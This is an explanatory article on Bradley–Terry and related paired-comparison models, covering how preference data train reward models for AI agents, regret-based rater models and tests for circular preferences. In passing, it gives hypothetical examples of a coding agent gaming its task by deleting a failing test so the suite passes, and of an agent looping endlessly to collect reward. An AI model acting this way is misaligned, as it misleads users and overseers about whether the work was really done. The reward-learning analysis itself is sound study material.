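# Limits of pairwise comparison models for learning what people want from agents

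## How paired-comparison models turn choices into scores

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that have no natural unit, such as the taste of a sauce, the strength of a chess player or the helpfulness of an AI system. People look at two items at a time and pick one, and a statistical model called a paired-comparison model turns the choices into a score for each item. Developers of AI agents use this method to learn what people want an agent to do, and they usually choose the Bradley–Terry model. Its classic applications are taste tests and sport, as Butler notes in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*.

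Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails because a function for reading dates breaks on dates without a time zone. The agent could read the function and the code around it (A) or edit the function straight away (B). Each of these is a *step*, one action an agent takes in a given situation, such as a tool call, an edit or a question to the user. A *run* is the whole sequence of an agent's steps and their results. The developer shows A and B to *raters*, people who compare or score steps or runs, and records which one they prefer. From many such records, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict people's judgments. The developer can then use this model to train the agent, select among its candidate steps or check its behaviour.

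When raters only have to choose which of two options is better, they don't need to agree on what a seven out of ten means. But one choice carries very little information, so turning choices into scores also requires assumptions, most of which are built into the model's formula.

### Origins

The method comes partly from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to place things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a scale of excellence. He started from the fact that the same observer, looking at the same pair twice, may choose differently. This inconsistency makes it possible to measure the distance between two specimens. They lie far apart on the scale if observers prefer one of them 95% of the time, and close together if observers prefer it 55% of the time.

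The other origin of these models is in chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rank players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, and he wrote down the formula now called the Bradley-Terry model. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, though many authors cite it as 1929. Hardly anyone took up the formula. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choices among any number of options.

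Most people who have encountered a paired-comparison model know it from chess ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system that the United States Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation since 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, which makes his original system closer to Thurstone's model than to Zermelo's. The version in Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* uses Zermelo's formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

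### The formula and the errors behind it

In the Bradley–Terry model every item $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, or about 2.7.

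The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The scores are therefore *identifiable*, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of the kind collected, only up to an added constant. A score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of the alternatives. Elo set the constant by convention, keeping 2000 as the reference point for a strong club player because chess players were used to it.

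Why the logistic function, and not some other S-shaped curve? Hamilton and colleagues collect over a dozen justifications. The one that says most about raters supposes that a rater who looks at A does not perceive its score exactly. The rater perceives $s_A + \varepsilon_A$, the score plus a random error, perceives B with an error of its own, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that item $i$'s perceived quality falls below some value $x$ is then

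$$F_i(x) = \exp\left(-e^{s_i}e^{-x}\right)$$

For A to win, A's perceived quality has to land at some $x$ and B's has to land below it. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_B(x)\,F_A'(x)\,dx = e^{s_A}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\left(-(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})\,e^{-x}\right)dx = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

because the last integral equals $1/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$. That is the Bradley–Terry formula.

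Thurstone told the same story with normal errors. His general law reads

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $x_{AB}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed share of choices for A, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much the impression of each item fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. In his simplest case, Case V, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large. With their common size as the unit, the chance that A beats B becomes $\Phi\left((S_A-S_B)/\sqrt{2}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

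Hamilton and colleagues use a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh to explain the difference between the two curves psychologically. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its errors follow a normal distribution, whereas if the strongest stimulus decides, they follow a Gumbel distribution (for most ordinary kinds of stimulus). It is unclear which better describes someone reading an agent's log, but in practice the two models usually fit about equally well and differ mainly at the extremes.

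Thurstone's simplifying assumption that impressions of every item fluctuate equally probably matters more. His general law lets an ambiguous item have a wider spread of impressions than a plain one, but Bradley–Terry, like Case V, gives every item the same spread. A clever but risky edit that raters find brilliant one day and reckless the next therefore gets a single score, with the same assumed spread as a routine file read.

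### Fewer scores than pairs

Add a third option for the coding agent: C, run the entire test suite, which takes twenty minutes. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain. Odds of 2.7 to 1 twice over make 7.3 to 1, so A must beat C 88% of the time. (Thurstone's Case V gives 89%. With two links of 95% the gap is wider: the model's chance of an upset between the ends of the chain is about 1 in 360 under Bradley–Terry and 1 in 2,000 under Case V.)

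Real raters may not behave that way. A and C both gather information and change nothing, so someone who sees them side by side may ask which would tell the agent more, a question that does not come up when one option is an edit. The true figure for A against C could be 60%, or it could be 45%, in which case the preferences are circular and no set of scores can reproduce them.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability. The Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free scores, since one of the $n$ can be set to zero. Three items therefore have three probabilities but only two free scores, and a hundred items have 4,950 probabilities but only 99 free scores.

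A developer can use the model to estimate preferences for all 4,950 pairs of 100 items without collecting data on most of them, as long as the comparisons link all the items together. But the model can go wrong because it has only 99 free scores, and the formula determines the other 4,851 numbers regardless of what raters would actually have said. Data on those extra pairs can test the model. Thurstone made a similar count. With a separate fluctuation for each specimen and one shared correlation, he found that he needed at least five specimens before the ten observed proportions outnumbered his nine unknowns.

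Once we know which pairs of items were compared and how often, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every item with the same number of wins, so the scores do not change. A developer therefore cannot detect circular preferences from the scores and has to look at the results for individual pairs.

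### From scores to a reward model

So far each item has had its own score, estimated from its wins and losses. This works for ranking chatbots because each one is compared many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public arena where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

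In training data for a reward model, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses therefore come with $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. Separate scores would not work here. If A beat B in their only comparison, the best-fitting difference between their scores is infinite, because any finite difference gives B some chance of winning and B never wins in the data. A step that the agent proposes later would also have no score.

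The way out is to compute the score from a description of the item. Statisticians were doing this by 1973, with scores that were weighted sums of an item's known features, so that one could rate a new team from its line-up or its budget before it had played. A *scalar reward model* does the same with a neural network and text. It gives each item one number, $r(x, y)$, without seeing the alternatives. For an agent, $x$ is the situation (the task, the code, everything the agent has seen so far) and $y$ is the step; to score whole runs, $x$ is the task and $y$ the run. The network is commonly a language model altered to put out a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives its training loss from the Bradley–Terry formula. If $y_w$ is the step the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, the loss for that comparison is

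$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all comparisons small. This is maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo applied to chess results: choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

If the network scores the preferred step one point higher than the other, it predicts the rater's choice with 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred step one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes on the difference between the scores with a strength equal to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident mistakes change the network most.

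In this setting, the data also leave a separate constant undetermined for each situation. Both steps in a comparison normally start from the same situation, so adding the same amount to every score in that situation changes no prediction. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a step that scores 4 in one situation is better than a step that scores 2 in another, even though the network outputs both scores.

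A network trained this way scores steps that nobody has compared by their similarity to steps that people have compared. A score may therefore be wrong for two reasons, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists as separate approximations. The formula may misdescribe how people choose, or the network may generalise badly from its training examples. More data of the same kind can fix poor generalisation but not a wrong formula. How much a wrong formula matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that, for choosing the best response, the scores only need to rank the responses correctly.

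### What the formula takes for granted

Elo warned that a rating formula without a derivation is "likely to contain hidden assumptions which may not conform to reality." Bradley–Terry has its derivations, so its assumptions are at least open to inspection. Four of them matter for agents:

- All the qualities people care about in a step, such as speed, caution and tidiness, combine into one scale, so that a single number per step accounts for every comparison.
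- The ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).
- Circumstances that are not part of the items, such as which step the rater saw first or how tired the rater was, have no influence on the choice.
- Raters are interchangeable, so that it makes no difference whose judgment a comparison records.

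The last of these is built into the error term. In Sun and colleagues' version, each rater is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes entirely from differences in bias between raters. The formula is the same as for a single rater whose choices vary. A 73% preference for reading the code first may mean that every rater leans mildly that way, or that about three quarters of raters always want it and the rest never do. The score does not distinguish between these cases. Thurstone recognised this problem in 1927 and thought it safe to pool a group of judges unless prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen split the group.

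People who work with language models often doubt these assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi name circular preferences and disagreement between raters as ways the model fails, and the slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* add that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is framed. These are reasons to test the assumptions on agent data, but they don't establish how large the failures are.

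Scalar reward models also have alternatives. A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to write an assessment before it gives a verdict or a score. A *rubric-based reward model* checks an item against written criteria, such as whether the agent ran the tests before it declared the bug fixed, and combines the results. Neither design automatically removes the assumptions. For example, a rubric that adds its checks into one total still puts every step on a single scale, with weights that somebody had to choose.

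## Deciding what people compare: an outcome, a step or a decision

A developer has to decide what raters will compare. It could be two candidate steps from one situation, two finished runs, or two *segments* (stretches of consecutive steps cut from longer runs). Much of the research on learning from comparisons uses segments.

Suppose a rater compares two segments from the coding agent that has to fix the failing date test. In one, the agent deletes the test, and the test suite passes. In the other, it reads the date function and finds the bug but hasn't changed anything yet. The rater may pick the first segment if they count only results so far, but will pick the second if they judge how well placed the agent now is to fix the bug, or how sensibly it is working. The data contain only the pick, so the developer has to assume what the rater was judging.

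### Partial return and regret

Suppose every step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$, a number for how much the rater values what happens at that step. The *partial return* of a segment $G$ with $n$ steps is the sum of the rewards earned within it:

$$R(G)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Most work on segments uses partial return as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that $G$ beats $H$ with probability $\sigma(R(G)-R(H))$. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores the situations in which a segment begins and ends. They propose *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onward if it always decides as well as possible. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes step $a$ and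 decides as well as possible after that. Then

$$\text{regret}(G)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

and $G$ beats $H$ with probability $\sigma(\text{regret}(H)-\text{regret}(G))$. The best available step adds nothing to regret, and any worse step adds something. For a single step, researchers often reverse the sign and speak of its *advantage*, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is zero for the best step and negative for the others.

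If every step has a certain result, then $Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})$. The values of the situations in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(G)=V(s_0)-\big(R(G)+V(s_n)\big)$$

Knox and colleagues describe two segments that the two models rank differently. In both, a car is moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but heads for the wall, and the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first segment because the scrape reduces the reward in the second, while the crash in the first hasn't happened yet.

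Suppose a car loses 5 points for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and nothing else counts. The doomed car has a partial return of 0, but the value of its situation falls from 0 to −100, so its regret is 100. The other car has a partial return of −5. A scrape was the best outcome available to it at the start, so the value of its situation rises from −5 to 0 and its regret is 0. Most people would presumably prefer the other car, which has the lower regret despite its lower partial return.

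Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has collected a large reward and reached an excellent position, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The same is true of an agent that deploys an untested fix that happens to work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the position reached as a separate basis for judgment, called the change in expected return, $R(G)+V(s_n)-V(s_0)$. It equals regret with the sign reversed only when results are certain.

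Partial return and regret predict the same choices between two whole runs that start from the same situation and involve no chance, because their starting values are equal and no reward remains after either ends. The predictions can differ when people compare only parts of runs.

### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues studied how people judge segments by recruiting subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and teaching them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. It lost a point or two with each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let the subjects practice driving the van. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the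 task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

| Model | Loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Guessing (50% each) | 0.69 |

Regret predicts better, though neither model predicts very well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every observed choice a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. Pairs with the same difference in partial return give stronger evidence that the van's position influenced subjects beyond the rewards collected. Within groups of such pairs, subjects still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

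The researchers also learned a reward function from the preferences under each model and computed the best *policy*, or rule for choosing steps, for that function. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences per training set, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually performed slightly better. The choice of model can still matter with plenty of data, because the partial return model's results depended on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had gathered solely to help it. Without that batch, the policies it produced were worse than moving at random.

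The experiment's conditions also favoured the regret model, because the subjects knew the rewards and had practised the task. Someone who reviews an agent's work in an unfamiliar codebase may have little idea what the best next step would have been. However, the researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best moves were not, and the regret model still did better.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

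Even unlimited data of the usual kind cannot fully determine the reward function. Suppose raters judge by partial return and always compare segments of equal length $n$. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step adds $cn$ to both sides of every comparison, so the differences in return and the predicted choices stay the same.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step may change the agent's best behaviour, because whole runs differ in length. A run of two steps worth 0.6 each totals 1.2 and beats a run of five steps worth 0.2 each, which totals 1.0. Add 1 to every step and the totals become 3.2 and 6.0, so the longer run wins. Knox and colleagues describe a grid where every step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between segments of different lengths would determine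 the constant, because $c$ would be added more times to one segment's total than to the other's.

Comparing single steps within one situation leaves more open, since every situation then has an arbitrary offset $b(s)$ of its own. The learned score is

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+b(s)$$

Over a whole run the scores add up to

$$\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t b(s_t)$$

Two runs that pass through different situations pick up different offsets, and the data don't limit the size of these offsets. The constant shift is the special case where $b(s)=c$ for every $s$.

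For example, suppose one coding run reads the date function (score 1) and then fixes it (score 1), for a total of 2. Another run edits the function straight away (score 0), sees the edit fail and repairs it (score 1.5), for a total of 1.5. Adding 1 to every score in the situation "the edit has failed" changes no predicted choice, but it raises the careless second run's total to 2.5, above the first run's. This happens even though both runs have two steps, so making runs equally long doesn't prevent the problem. In a trained reward model, such offsets come from its initial weights and from how it happens to generalise. A developer can use the model's scores to rank the steps available in one situation, but can't simply sum them to score a run.

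Segment comparisons have the opposite problem because, as *PAWS* (2026) points out, they constrain only a segment's total score. A total of 3 over three steps could mean scores of 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0. Most methods still use the learned function to score individual steps. When training the agent, *PAWS* instead scores whole segments, which are what people compared.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

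If raters judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the reward network learns approximate advantages instead of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how much harm this does.

Treating advantages as rewards does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best step in every situation scores 0 and every other step scores less, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, only by taking the best step every time. Training can also be faster, because each score already reflects a step's long-term consequences and the agent doesn't have to wait for a distant reward.

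Errors in learned advantages can affect whether an agent ever stops. If a coding agent maximises its total score, and rerunning the tests is a loop that returns it to where it started with a total of +0.1, it will rerun them forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even when the task requires it to keep going. Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring step each time, in 1,080 trials on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 trials, and in 73 of those, whether the best loop's total was positive or negative correctly predicted which method did better.

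A partial remedy is to let segments run past the end of a task, with extra steps that earn zero. This ties the scores to a fixed point, and in the researchers' experiments it moved the best score in each situation closer to 0. Another option is to subtract the best score in each situation, which removes the offsets $b(s)$ if raters judge by regret. The researchers advise against this in practice because it can change which behaviour is best if raters instead judge by partial return. It also requires knowing the best available step, and an agent that can type any command has no finite list of steps to search.

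Mistaking an advantage for a reward causes few problems in chatbot fine-tuning. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each response by itself, which amounts to picking the response with the highest advantage. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone adds up the scores from the same kind of reward model over an agent's run.

### What raters expect to happen next

Regret requires raters to know what the best decision would have been, but they may be wrong about how the environment works. Suppose a rater prefers the immediate edit because they believe only one file uses the date function, when twelve do. The developer wants to learn the rater's goal (working software) without also learning the mistake.

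Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a learning system can mistake a rater's false belief for a reward. In their example, a robot in a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One path goes to the left edge, and another carries twice the penalty but makes progress towards the treasure. A rater who believes that leaving the grid on the left means reappearing on the right picks the path to the left edge. If the learning system is built on the correct layout, without wrapping, and on the assumption that the rater knows this layout, then under the regret model it can explain the choice only by a large reward at the left edge.

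Their alternative adds the rater's own estimate of the future to the rewards collected:

$$\text{score}(G)=R(G)+\hat V(s_n)$$

The developer learns both $r$ and $\hat V$ from the comparisons. The mistaken belief then ends up in $\hat V$, which the developer can discard, leaving the goal in $r$. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the method recovered the same reward function from two artificial raters, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around at its edges. Reducing the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same square, because $\hat V(s_n)$ then cancels.

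Marklund and Van Roy's method works when raters judge by partial return, or by partial return plus their own forecast. But they show that none of the three models is sure to recover the goal when raters judge by regret and have wrong beliefs.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by predicting its likely result and comparing that with the best result they can imagine. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which raters extrapolate from what they have seen but don't need to know the best possible decisions. This seems to assume less about people reading agent logs.

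Raters may also give some possible outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated users who judged a robot moving among pedestrians and overweighted rare collisions. A learner that assumed users weighted outcomes by probability learned a distorted reward function and chose worse actions than a learner that modelled the users' attitude to risk. When the simulated users did weight outcomes by probability, the first learner did better. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what would happen if raters behaved this way, not how often they do. It is also unclear whether learning methods for agents should correct for this weighting, since a user who hates even a tiny chance of losing files may simply want a careful agent.

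### Whether instructions change how people judge

A developer could try to get raters to choose in the way the model predicts, rather than look for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

Displaying each segment's partial return or regret next to it worked for both quantities, but it is impractical because computing these numbers requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten subjects per group, when they judged the game they had trained on. In a new game with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but people trained on regret showed no such shift. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret-trained subjects reported more trouble concentrating.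 Untrained subjects were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

The simplest method, tested with nine subjects per group, was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to the position reached, but this unintentionally moved answers significantly towards regret.

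Getting people's answers to fit a preference model doesn't guarantee a better reward function either. People who had learned to judge by partial return did so, but the rewards learned from their answers were still poor, which the researchers attributed to the identification problems of partial return. The groups were small, so the results on wording are only suggestive. They indicate that an ordinary question already gets answers closer to regret than to partial return, and that developers should test a new wording before relying on it.

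### Estimating the value of a tool call

Comparing decisions assumes that someone can tell a good decision from a bad one, which is hard when an agent has many tools and many steps left. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined fork points, where an agent can continue from the same context with different tools. At 49% of them, the agent's language model ranked a tool above an alternative that had a higher success rate.

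The number is only tentative evidence that the agent chooses no better than chance, because it comes from a pilot analysis and the paper states neither the model nor the number of fork points. Success rates based on a handful of runs are also noisy, and where two tools compete, noise alone would push the figure towards 50%. The same pilot does suggest that bad choices are hard to undo. Of the runs that failed, 95% could not be rescued by going back one step, and 76% could not be rescued by going back four.

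Li and colleagues define the value of a step as the probability that the task will succeed if the agent takes it:

$$V(s,a)=P(\text{success}\mid s,a)$$

A log shows what happened after the tool the agent chose, not what would have happened after another. The researchers therefore build pairs of alternatives from three sources:

- Where logged runs took different tools from closely matching contexts, they compare the share of runs that went on to succeed.
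- A simulator assigns success probabilities to tools and to the transitions between them, partly based on how often they occur in the logs. It multiplies the probabilities along a possible continuation for each alternative.
- A language model reads both options in one prompt, imagines how each would continue and judges whether the task would succeed. The researchers repeat this five times and average the verdicts.

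A separate model is trained on these pairs to predict each step's value and, as a second training target, the gap between the two values. When the agent runs, it proposes three tool calls at each step, and the system executes the one with the highest predicted value multiplied by the model's confidence.

One of their examples is a request to complete unfinished quizzes on the teaching platform Canvas. After finding a quiz, an agent without the value model tried to list its questions right away. The run failed because Canvas only allows this once someone has started an attempt. The value model estimated a 0.74 chance of success for starting an attempt and 0.28 for listing the questions. A rater who didn't know Canvas's rule could easily have chosen listing the questions, because it looks like a sensible next step.

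Across three benchmarks and two small language models from 2024, the system completed 49.7% of tasks on average, about ten points more than the best earlier method in each setting. A language model judged success, and partial completion counted. Without the training target for the gap, the average fell to 41.9%, so learning to compare alternatives seems to help beyond learning their values separately. But the predictions get much worse on long tasks. The correlation between predicted and observed gaps was 0.90 on a benchmark with about three tool calls per task, and 0.31 on one with more than thirteen.

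Probabilities of success have a fixed zero and unit, with no arbitrary offset, so a 0.7 in one situation is a higher chance of success than a 0.4 in another. But they mix the quality of a decision with the difficulty of the situation, so the best move in a nearly hopeless position still scores low. Subtracting a step's value from that of the best alternative approximates the step's regret, measured in lost probability of success. This is only an approximation because the logs reflect how real agents continued, and those agents may not have continued well.

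No human raters took part. A developer can learn from the values that an agent should start the quiz attempt before listing the questions, but not whether the user wanted to be asked before the agent submitted any answers.

### What to show raters and what to ask them

What to show depends on what the developer wants to do with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Show | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent's next step | Two steps from the same situation, with what the agent knew at the time | Which is the better decision? |
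| Rank finished work | Two complete runs on the same task | Which run would you rather have had, including its cost and side effects? |
| Learn what people value along the way | Two segments with the same start and the same end, if possible of different lengths | Which way of getting there do you prefer? |

When raters compare single steps, it makes sense to hide what happened afterwards, or they will reward lucky guesses. The resulting scores are good for choosing among the options in one situation, but the developer shouldn't add them up across situations.

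Comparing complete runs avoids most of the disagreement between partial return and regret. Because the runs vary in length, the comparisons also determine the constant added to each step's reward. But a single judgement about a forty-step run gives little information about which steps mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs despite this, partly because labelling short segments by their summed rewards doesn't match how people judge.

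Preferences between two segments are much easier to interpret when both segments start in the same state and end in the same state. If results are certain, the values of the shared start and end cancel, and partial return, regret and Marklund and Van Roy's score all reduce to the same difference in rewards. For example, two matched coding segments might end with the same correct fix, but in one the agent first asked the user a question, and in the other it ran the test suite three times. A preference between them then has to be about the question and the waiting. Matching segments this way takes more work, because real logs will rarely contain such pairs and a developer would usually have to construct them.

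Asking raters for their reasons also helps. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and record both their choice and the reason for it. For agents, it would also be useful to ask what the rater expects to happen next. If a rater prefers the immediate edit because "nothing else uses this function", the developer can search the code to check whether that is true.

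## Testing whether one scale fits the judgments

Because Bradley–Terry scores don't reveal whether raters' choices fit a single scale, a developer has to test this on the choices themselves.

### What a single scale requires

*Stochastic transitivity* is the requirement that choice probabilities fit one ranking. Here, $P_{AB}$ is the chance that raters choose A over B. If $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are both at least 50%, the weak form requires $P_{AC}$ to be at least 50% too. The strong form requires $P_{AC}$ to be at least as high as the larger of $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$.

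Bradley–Terry requires more than either form. The odds of A over B are $e^{s_A-s_B}$, so the scores cancel when we multiply the odds around a loop of three steps:

$$\frac{P_{AB}}{P_{BA}}\cdot\frac{P_{BC}}{P_{CB}}\cdot\frac{P_{CA}}{P_{AC}}=1$$

This is the product rule, and it determines the third probability once we know the other two. In the earlier example, raters preferred reading the code (A) to editing it (B), and editing it to running every test (C), 73% of the time each. Their choices between A and C decide what kind of model can fit:

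| Share choosing A over C | What fits |
|---|---|
| 45% | No ranking, because weak transitivity fails |
| 60% | A ranking, but no model based on score differences, because strong transitivity fails |
| 80% | One scale, but with a different curve from Bradley–Terry's |
| 88% | Bradley–Terry |

Fang and colleagues explain that strong transitivity holds for any model that uses a rising curve to turn score differences into probabilities, including Thurstone's. Switching to another such curve would therefore not help at 60%.

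If a rater judges each of the three pairs once, independently, $P_{AB}P_{BC}P_{CA}$ is the chance of the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A", and $P_{BA}P_{CB}P_{AC}$ is the chance of the reverse cycle. Bradley–Terry allows such cycles, but the product rule requires both directions to be equally likely. With $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ at 73% and $P_{AC}$ at 88%, each direction has a 6.4% chance, so 13% of rounds produce a cycle even when the model is exactly right.

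### A cycle that the scores hide

Now suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, each step wins 60 times against one alternative and 40 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins. All three steps therefore get equal scores, and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, as it would if raters had no preferences.

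The problem is also hard to detect from the training loss. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an average loss of 0.693, and the best possible predictions, 60% for each of the three preferences, give 0.673. A developer who saw only the loss would probably conclude that the raters were noisy.

### Counting circular triads

The oldest test, which Kendall and Babington Smith published in 1940, needs one rater who has judged every pair once. It counts *circular triads*, sets of three items in which each item beats one of the others. If there are $n$ items and item $i$ wins $w_i$ times, the number of circular triads is

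$$d=\frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

Suppose five steps win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The first term is 15 and the squared wins add up to 24, half of which is 12, so $d = 15 - 12 = 3$. The formula works because every triad that is not circular contains exactly one step that beats both of the others. A step with three wins beats both others in three triads, and a step with two wins does so in one. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 non-circular triads out of ten, so the remaining three are circular.

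The maximum number of circular triads, $d_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for an odd number of items, or 5 for five steps, and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for an even number. The documentation of *circular function*, a tool for the statistics language R, gives these maxima and Kendall's coefficient of consistency, $1-d/d_{\max}$, where $d$ is the observed number of circular triads. The coefficient here is 0.4.

This rater's three circular triads out of ten are no better than chance. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a rater who flips coins makes a quarter of triads circular on average, or 2.5 out of ten. Having no circular triads on five steps is also weak evidence of consistency, because coin flips produce that result 12% of the time. With eight steps, they do so about once in 6,700 attempts.

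The count works well for detecting careless or indifferent raters but poorly for detecting the 60% cycle. Raters with those preferences would give circular answers in 28% of rounds, hardly more than the 25% expected from coin flips. The direction of the circular answers distinguishes these raters, since 22% of rounds would run one way and 6% the other.

### Comparing predicted and observed frequencies

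A goodness-of-fit test compares the model's predictions with how often raters actually chose each item. If every pair has $k$ judgments, $p_{ij}$ is the observed share of choices for $i$ over $j$ and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share that the fitted scores predict, then

$$X^2=\sum_{i<j}\frac{k\,(p_{ij}-\hat p_{ij})^2}{\hat p_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})}$$

If Bradley–Terry holds and $k$ is reasonably large, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs minus the number of free scores. Three steps give one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

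The 60% cycle adds $0.12k$ to $X^2$. With ten judgments per pair, that is only 1.2, so the test would usually miss the cycle. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 65 judgments per pair, or nearly 200 in total for just three steps. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) study how large a departure from the model must be for a test to detect it with a given number of comparisons per pair. They extend the approach to other curves in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025), which helps a developer tell whether the curve or the scale is wrong.

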